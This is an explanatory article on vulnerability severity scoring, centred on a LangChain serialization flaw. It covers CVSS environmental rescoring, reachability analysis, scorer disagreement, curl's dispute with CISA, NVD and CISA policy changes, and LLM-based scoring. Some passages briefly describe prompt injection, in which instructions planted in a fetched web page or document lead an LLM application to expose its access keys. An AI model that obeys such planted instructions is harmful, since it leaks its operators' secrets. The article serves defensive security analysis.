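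One of the 30 applications, the AI coding agent RA.Aid, contained the LangChain flaw. Podder and colleagues found the unfixed code in the installed package and a path to it, so RA.Aid's developers could not justify a score of 0 by saying that the application never reaches the code. But as Pu and colleagues point out, an attacker needs both a path to the faulty function and the ability to send it suitable input. A reachability test doesn't show whether outsiders control the data or whether the environment contains valuable secrets, so it can't establish whether the right score is 5.1 or 10.0.

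Reachability still helps in deciding what to fix first. In the 29 applications with at least one flaw that had unfixed code on a reachable path, sorting by CVSS base score put the first such flaw in 17th place on average. Podder and colleagues' ranking put it third or fourth. The comparison is biased towards their method, because they used the same reachability results to rank the flaws and to decide which ones should have come first.

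### When a tool wrongly finds no path

A wrong "not reachable" verdict is dangerous because it can reduce a real flaw's score to 0. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) tested such verdicts in *When Static Reachability Says No*. They used Joern, a tool that analyses code without running it, to find functions that two Python programs supposedly could not reach, then ran the programs and recorded which functions executed.

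| Program | Functions judged unreachable | Of those, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema, which records terminal sessions | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r, which finds a website's subdomains | 24 | 19 |

The tool missed calls that Python makes indirectly, such as when a program stores a function or class in a variable and uses it later. A single missed call can hide everything that depends on it. In asciinema, adding four missing calls made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

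These error rates don't apply to Python programs in general, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested one tool and deliberately chose programs where its results disagreed with a hand-made map of function calls. But in asciinema they also found five possible security problems in functions that the tool had marked as unreachable, and all five functions ran. They tried a rule that changed doubtful verdicts to "unknown", which caught 62 of the 113 errors but none of those five.

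An analyst therefore needs stronger evidence for a 0 than one tool's failure to find a path. Running the application can show that a function is reachable but can't rule it out, because a function that stays idle during a test might run later. Podder and colleagues allow for such errors in their ranking by giving a flaw a priority of 0 only if the faulty component is missing. If the code is present but seems unreachable, they reduce the flaw's priority, and if they have confirmed that the code is unfixed, they keep the priority at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

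CVSS has no value for "unknown", so an analyst who can't establish the call path should keep the worst-case value and record the doubt.

### When a lowered score becomes wrong

A correct score can become wrong without any change to the flaw. Suppose the analyst's notebook proves useful, and colleagues gradually extend it:

| Change to the notebook | New facts in the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
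| None | AV:L, S:U, C:L | 5.1 |
| It starts reading web pages every night | AV:N | 6.5 |
| Someone adds the password for a customer database | C:H | 8.2 |
| It gains access to private services that trust its machine | S:C | 9.3 |

Each row keeps the changes from the rows above. Each addition may seem minor to the person making it, but together they return the notebook to the worst case without any change to LangChain.

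A score of 0 can change even more abruptly. If a developer adds LangChain's conversation-history feature to give a chatbot a memory, the flaw's score could go from 0 to 9.3. The scanner may give no new warning, because the LangChain version hasn't changed and someone has already dismissed the alert.

FIRST leaves each organisation to decide when to review its environmental scores. A yearly review would be too slow for an application that gains a new tool every week. It makes more sense to check the score whenever someone adds a data source, tool, credential or network connection, or removes an approval step. Developers already review most of these changes, so they could check the assumptions behind lowered scores at the same time.

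### FIRST's maturity levels

In its guide for organisations that use CVSS scores, FIRST describes progress towards local scoring as a series of levels:

| Level | What the organisation uses | Who supplies the added information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No CVSS scores | Nobody |
| 1 | Base scores | The vendor |
| 2 | Base and threat metrics | Threat-intelligence services |
| 3 | Base, threat and environmental metrics | The organisation itself |

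An organisation can add a plus sign to its level if it also uses the supplemental metrics. FIRST puts threat metrics before environmental ones because organisations can get exploit information for free and apply it automatically. Environmental metrics depend on facts that no outside service can supply, such as which keys a company's chatbot holds. FIRST suggests starting with facts that are easier to collect, such as each system's network location and the importance of its data, and taking them from the company's equipment inventory.

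The guide also matches common defences to metrics. In a worked example under CVSS 4.0, a firewall lowers a score from 9.3 to 8.7, and an intrusion prevention system, which blocks recognised attacks, lowers it to 7.7. Adding restricted access, document checks, encryption, read-only systems and spare servers lowers it to 1.0, or to 0.1 if there is no known exploit.

FIRST recommends confirming that a defence works before counting it, but it also encourages organisations to apply some changes in bulk, for instance to every machine behind a certain firewall. This is risky for the LangChain flaw:

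- **Firewall:** An attacker can put instructions in a web page or document that the application fetches, so blocking incoming connections doesn't stop the attack.
- **Intrusion prevention:** FIRST accepts this defence only if the system has a tested signature for the flaw. An attacker can reword a prompt injection in countless ways, so a reliable signature would be hard to write.
- **Encryption:** Encrypting the disk doesn't protect a key that the running application can already read.

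If an operator nevertheless applied all three under version 3.1, as `MAV:A/MAC:H/MC:L`, the flaw's score would fall from 9.3 to 4.7, even though an attacker could still steal the same key in the same way.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how many organisations use environmental metrics. FIRST calls it "rare" for organisations to add them without threat metrics, but gives no figures. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of CVSS users on whether people should adapt the base score with environmental metrics, temporal metrics, both or neither. The answers show what users consider good practice, which may differ from what their organisations do.

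### The incentive to score low

Operators often have a reason to prefer lower scores. If a company must fix Critical flaws within days, its staff can avoid an emergency update by bringing a score below 9.0. For the LangChain flaw, they would need to change only one metric:

| Single change to the 9.3 vector | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrity: None | 8.6 |
| Privileges Required: Low | 8.5 |
| Attack Vector: Adjacent | 8.2 |
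| User Interaction: Required | 8.2 |
| Scope: Unchanged | 8.2 |
| Attack Complexity: High | 7.5 |
| Confidentiality: Low | 7.2 |

Some of these changes will be correct in some deployments. But an analyst under pressure can pick the one that is easiest to defend without checking whether another fact would raise the score. FIRST's consumer guide may unintentionally encourage this, because every worked calculation in it lowers a score, and partway through it reassures readers who have not yet seen a "meaningful drop".

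Suppliers have mixed incentives. A low score worries fewer customers and reduces the pressure to release a fix quickly. But a supplier that scores a flaw too low may be blamed if attackers use it, and copying the library's score saves the work of investigating, so some suppliers will score too high.

A supplier can also declare that a flaw doesn't affect its product by publishing a statement in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format. Zhou and colleagues note that VEX only communicates the supplier's conclusion and doesn't verify it. According to Podder and colleagues, fewer than 5% of advisories come with a VEX statement.

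The main safeguard is to publish the full vector with a reason for each change. The reasons are needed because `MC:L` doesn't show whether the analyst checked the environment for keys or assumed there were none. FIRST says an organisation would document such a change for auditors and perhaps have a manager approve it.

For the notebook, a useful record could be short:

| Change | Reason | Evidence | Review if |
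|---|---|---|---|
| `MAV:L` | It reads only files that the team creates | Review of the code and its data sources | Someone adds an outside source |
| `MS:U` | It has no access to other systems | Test of its network connections | Someone connects a tool or service |
| `MC:L` | Its only key is for a trial account | List of its environment variables | Someone adds a key |

An operator may not want to publish this much about its defences, but it can show the record to auditors and to customers whose data is at risk. A supplier has less reason to keep secret how its product uses a library. If the supplier claims that the product never reaches the faulty code, it can list the LangChain features it searched for, the product versions it checked and the tests it ran, so that customers and researchers can look for a path to that code that it missed.

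## One general score or many local ones: the evidence

Rescoring a flaw for each deployment gives a more accurate score, but someone has to gather the facts about each application and keep them current. A CNA can score a library flaw once for all its users, often on the day the flaw becomes public. The large studies of scoring cover software in general, so their results apply to LangChain or PyTorch only by analogy.

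### What a shared score offers

When GitHub published the LangChain flaw, nobody could have listed all the applications it endangered, let alone scored each one. A single worst-case score could warn all their developers at once, including those who had no reason to investigate because they didn't know their application serialized anything. Some developers would check unnecessarily, but that would do them less harm than having their access keys stolen.

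Many organisations also have no local score to use instead. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS. Only 55% used temporal or environmental scores at work, although 70% wanted to adapt base scores in at least one of these ways. Use elsewhere may be lower, because the researchers recruited partly through security mailing lists and Reddit, where people are probably keener on CVSS than most. Most participants found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% considered it useful.

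### How consistently people score the same flaw

A shared score is less useful if it depends on who produces it. Wunder and colleagues asked each participant to assess four of eight flaws in ordinary software. For six of the flaws, they compared the answers with the values that FIRST's published examples support. They focused on three metrics that experienced analysts had called troublesome.

Two of the flaws were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in the browser of someone visiting a website. The reflected kind requires the victim to follow a malicious link, while the stored kind affects anyone who opens the page containing the code.

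| Flaw | Metric | Value that FIRST's examples support | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious document in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | About 60% |
| Malicious file in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | About 70% |
| Interception of an app's network traffic | Attack Vector | Network | About 60% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% |
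| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% |
| Acrobat, Chrome and an SQL injection | Scope | Unchanged | About 60% |
| Both kinds of cross-site scripting | Scope | Changed | About 40% |

About 60% of participants chose Unchanged for Scope whether or not it was the right answer, so their choices seem to have depended little on the flaw. Scope also accounts for the difference between GitHub's score of 9.3 and NVD's 8.2 for the LangChain flaw. The split over Acrobat was about whether a file from the internet counts as a network attack, the same question that makes model files hard to score.

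Nine months later, 59 participants rescored two flaws they had already seen, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 changed band, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. This near-even split suggests noise more than a general shift towards caution.

Years of experience with CVSS did not measurably change how often participants chose the supported values. Consulting FIRST's documents while scoring did help, but about 30% of participants had never read them, so they are unlikely to know the rule for libraries.

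The researchers picked metrics that often cause arguments, so a random sample of flaws and metrics might have produced more agreement. But they also picked metrics that depend relatively little on how people use the software. When participants complained that a flaw's description lacked context, 67 of the comments concerned impact, 18 attack complexity and 16 privileges, compared with 9 for Scope, 8 for Attack Vector and 3 for User Interaction. A library has no fixed context, so analysts scoring an LLM framework might disagree more. The worst-case rule could reduce that disagreement by having everyone assume high privileges, but the researchers did not test it.

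### Disagreement between official scorers

Survey participants had only a short description and little time, but organisations that publish scores professionally disagree too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared 44,180 CVE records that both NVD and a CNA had scored under CVSS 3.1. For 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), the median record differed from NVD's in at least one of the eight base metrics. In an older count of almost 25,000 CVEs with two scores, the security company VulnCheck found that the scores conflicted for 56%.

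The disagreements Zhang and colleagues found were mainly about attack complexity, user interaction and impact. Some CNAs were also inconsistent in their own scoring. In one example, Microsoft gave CVE records with identical descriptions ratings from Medium to Critical.

The researchers discussed cases with NVD, several CNAs and the group that maintains CVSS, and concluded that some differences between scores come from human error while others are justified. They also found that agreement had improved since 2025.

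NVD's own reviews show how scorers treat missing facts. For NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025), analysts checked 40 of GitHub's CVE records, and 245 of the 320 metric values matched. Where they did not match, NVD gave short reasons:

| What the published information left open | NVD's value | NVD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| How badly availability suffers | High | "No limiting factors for availability listed" |
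| Where the attacker must be | Network | "lack of available Information" |
| Whether the attack crosses a security boundary | Unchanged | "Unclear if Scope change occurs" |

NVD therefore assumed the worst about impact and Attack Vector but not about Scope. For CVE-2024-51736, GitHub chose Local for Attack Vector and None for all three impact metrics, which gives a score of 0. NVD chose Network and High for the same metrics, which gives 9.8. Depending on which score they followed, someone would either see no reason to act or start an emergency update.

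Zhang and colleagues found that when software is trained to predict severity from one organisation's scores, its accuracy can fall by 40% on another's. They warn that the software may learn the first organisation's appetite for risk instead of the severity of flaws.

### Inflated scores and actual attacks

Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source software, compared published scores with its own severity ratings. According to Expert Insights' *Research Reveals Major Flaws In CVE Program* (2025), it considered nearly 62% of the scored open-source CVEs overstated and about 19% accurate. Sonatype benefits if customers distrust public scores, and its ratings are not a neutral standard. Scores based on the reasonable worst case should also be higher than scores based on typical use, so part of the difference may come from analysts following FIRST's rule correctly.

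A better test of a score's value for setting priorities is whether attackers use the flaws that score high. The research group Epoch AI counts CVEs by severity in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), and its monthly figures for 2025 add up to 47,801, of which 19,605 (41%) were High or Critical. FIRST estimates that three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits. Even if all the CVEs with known exploits scored 7 or more, they would make up only about 7% to 12% of the High and Critical flaws. If a company fixed every flaw in those two bands, most of its effort would go to flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

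The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts exploitation and updates its estimates every day, while FIRST does not present the base score as a forecast. But an EPSS score may be missing when people need it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly security updates and found that 142 had no EPSS score on the day its researchers collected the data. A forecast for a CVE also doesn't account for whether a particular company's chatbot loads untrusted data, so it can replace the threat metrics more easily than the environmental ones.

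### curl's refusal to publish scores

The maintainers of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, do not give its flaws CVSS scores. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, explains why in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025). People have installed curl more than twenty billion times, on many kinds of systems and with almost endless build options. Stenberg argues that CVSS works when a scorer knows how people use a product, but tends to give flaws in a network library high scores whatever the circumstances. CVSS has no input for a flaw that affects only a few users or an unusual platform.

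High scores cause trouble for people whom the flaw does not endanger. Security scanners raise alerts when a score passes a threshold, and some companies' contracts require them to deal with each alert within a set number of days. Stenberg writes that some users have deleted parts of their operating system to stop a scanner's alerts.

The curl team instead rates each flaw Low, Medium, High or Critical, using its knowledge of the code and of how people use it. This leaves the CVSS field empty, so CISA often fills it in. The CVE Program allows CISA to add information to other organisations' records.

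In December 2024, the curl team announced CVE-2024-11053 and rated it Low because an attack needed unusual circumstances, but CISA scored it at 9.1. In *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans* (2024), a message to curl's users, Stenberg says he learned that weekend that security websites were reporting a critical curl flaw. He asked CISA to reduce the score to 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation. The team had also rated an earlier flaw, CVE-2023-27536, Low, while NVD scored it at 9.8. NVD lowered that score to 7.5 after Stenberg complained.

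The team considered publishing a fixed score for each of its four levels to keep others from adding their own. It decided against this because a CVSS score needs a full vector, and inventing a vector would be close to lying.

Stenberg's post drew several kinds of reply:

- **Maintainers don't know how people use their code.** One reader asked how the curl team could be confident in its guesses, since a bug might be critical for some users and irrelevant to others. Another answered that the team knows the normal uses well and has no record of rating flaws too low.
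- **CVSS already allows for local differences.** Some readers blamed untrained staff who never rescore, or CISA for scoring badly. They saw no fault in CVSS itself.
- **A common format helps everyone else.** One reader compared severity ratings without standard metrics to a recipe that calls for "enough flour".
- **Better guidance may help.** A member of the CVSS group at FIRST said it was discussing how library maintainers could publish separate scores for different platforms.

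Stenberg doubted that guidance would solve the problem, because no single score can suit every environment. He would prefer each user or distributor to score a flaw for their own uses, and FIRST also recommends this rescoring.

The fall from 9.1 to 3.4 supports part of his argument. CISA used CVSS for both scores, so using CVSS did not by itself make the flaw Critical. The first score seems to have come from people who knew too little about curl. Under version 4.0's definition, analysts should also discount severe but far-fetched attacks, so the worst-case rule need not have led to a 9.1.

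But curl's own ratings are general scores too. Giving a flaw a single Low rating for billions of installations means assuming something close to common use, where FIRST would assume the worst plausible use. Someone who runs curl in the unusual circumstances that an attack requires may need a stronger warning. Curl's ratings also reach fewer people than CISA's. A developer of scanning software replied that curl publishes its ratings in its own data files but not in the central CVE record, so a scanner that reads only the central record gets CISA's score.

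### NVD's change in April 2026

NVD used to give its own score to every CVE it analysed, even if a CNA had already scored it. NIST (2026) stopped doing this routinely on 15 April 2026. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NVD could not keep up, even though it processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year. Users can still email NVD to request a second score for a particular flaw.

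NIST says this reduces duplicated effort. A second score sometimes adds only noise, but it can also expose a hidden assumption. NVD published its 8.2 for the LangChain flaw three months before the change. If GitHub gave a similar flaw the same 9.3 now, most users would see only that score, with no hint that another analyst might read the Scope metric differently.

NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that if NVD has analysed a record without adding its own score, people may assume it accepts the CNA's. When the researchers counted such records as agreement, the share of CNAs whose median record differed from NVD's fell from 73% to 48%. If these records are counted this way, disagreement will appear to fall as NVD adds fewer second scores, even if analysts are no more consistent than before.

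The change makes the CNA's written explanation more important, since users can no longer use a second vector to see which values are debatable. It also gives more influence to suppliers that score their own products.

### CISA's decision tree

CISA has gone further and stopped using severity scores to set repair deadlines for US civilian agencies. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order dated 10 June, bases each deadline on four questions. It replaces the approach of two earlier orders. The 2019 order set deadlines for internet-facing systems by severity rating, but the 2021 order already relied on evidence of attacks, so CISA had begun to move away from scores before 2026.

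The method comes from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an analyst answers a few questions and follows a decision tree to an action. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the four inputs, each with two possible answers:

- **Known exploitation:** Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)?
- **Public exposure:** Can untrusted people reach the affected system over a public network?
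- **Automation:** Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain total control of the software or all the information on the system, or only part?

The answers lead to these deadlines:

| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Not automatable, partial impact | Not automatable, total impact | Automatable, partial impact | Automatable, total impact |
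|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days* | 3 days | 3 days* |

\* The agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in.

Agencies must follow these deadlines by 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use.

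The tree combines general and local judgments. CISA publishes answers to three of the questions, so an agency has to supply only the answer about exposure. That takes far less work than a full environmental score, but CISA's answers are incomplete. In *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, Garrity says they cover 45.8% of CVEs. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data to fill the gap.

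Neither CISA nor CERT/CC designed the tree for AI software. The next table shows the tree's results for the four LangChain deployments from the rescoring examples, as if a federal agency ran each one. The results assume that the flaw is not in KEV and has partial technical impact, the rating CISA gave the JavaScript version.

| Deployment | CVSS 3.1 score | Deadline if not automatable | Deadline if automatable |
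|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with access keys | 9.3 | 60 days | 14 days |
| Notebook that reads only local files | 5.1 | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| Public service with credentials for bank records | 10.0 | 60 days | 14 days |
| Public program that never uses the affected features | 0 | 60 days | 14 days |

The one local question distinguishes the notebook from the rest, but not the bank service from the harmless program, because no input covers the value of the data or whether the application reaches the faulty code. An agency that needs those distinctions still has to examine the application.

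The exposure question also fits LLM applications poorly. If the notebook starts reading web pages, its CVSS score rises from 5.1 to 6.5. But outsiders still cannot connect to it, so under CERT/CC's definition it is not publicly exposed, and its deadline stays the same. FedRAMP's test for cloud providers is broader. Providers must judge whether the vulnerability itself is likely to be reachable over the internet, wording that could cover a malicious web page.

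Unlike CVSS, SSVC makes some allowance for attacks that work only occasionally. It rates an exploit's impact as partial if the attacker has only a low chance of gaining total control. This could suit a prompt injection that rarely succeeds, but CERT/CC does not say how low the chance must be or mention repeated attempts.

A tree with five possible outcomes also cannot rank flaws as finely as a numerical score. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared several systems and found that SSVC separated the flaws in its dataset much less than the numerical scores did. This matters less for deadlines, since an agency only needs to know which flaws to fix this week. Many of the finer distinctions in CVSS are also smaller than the differences between analysts' scores for the same flaw.

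The new system still includes worst-case assumptions. FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. And CISA must judge the impact of a library flaw without knowing which program contains it.

### More severe flaws and less time to score them

The number of severe flaws has grown quickly since April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI (2026) counted the High and Critical CVEs published by 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Linux. The monthly record before the announcement was about 490, and the total reached about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. Epoch AI first reported that June's total was more than 3.5 times the old record, but later revisions to the 2025 scores raised that record and reduced the multiple to just over three.

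Epoch AI's data show 7,995 High and Critical CVEs across all CNAs in November 2026, up from a monthly average of about 1,630 in 2025. These figures cover all kinds of software, so they are evidence that AI is helping people find flaws, not that AI frameworks have become less secure. Epoch AI notes that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the rise.

This growth makes inflated scores more harmful, because each one takes attention from a larger amount of urgent work. Maintainers are under pressure as well. The curl project announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that it would not accept vulnerability reports during July.

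Local scoring also takes more time as the number of flaws rises. Participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey reported a median of five minutes per CVSS assessment. Suppose a company learns of 100 severe flaws a month and each affects ten of its applications. Rescoring all 1,000 combinations at that rate would take 83 hours. If the number of flaws rose fivefold, the work would take 417 hours, more than two full-time analysts can do in a month. Five minutes is optimistic for a flaw like LangChain's, because someone has to trace the code and check which secrets the application holds.

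AI could do some of this work, but it needs more than the CVE record. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had six language models score over 31,000 flaws from their descriptions alone. The table compares GPT-5, the most accurate model, with a baseline that always guesses the most common value.

| Metric | Always guessing the most common value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
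| Attack Complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% |
| Privileges Required | 49.5% | 71.6% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% |
| User Interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% |

The models often made the same mistakes, and combining their answers helped only slightly. Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute this partly to descriptions that are ambiguous or leave out essential context. The published vectors they used as correct answers are also inconsistent, which limits how accurate any model could appear. No model, including today's much more capable ones, can work out from a one-paragraph description which deployment an analyst had in mind. An AI agent with access to an application's code and settings could look up many of the local facts.

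A company can also record whether each application reads outside text, which keys it holds and which systems it can reach, because these facts apply to every flaw in every library the application uses. Analysts then only have to check the call path for each new flaw. If eight of the ten affected applications in the example handle no outside data, and the company has recorded this reliably, its analysts can start with the 200 combinations that involve the other two. At five minutes each, those take 17 hours, or 83 after a fivefold rise. But the company can only use this record if it knows which facts the published score assumed.
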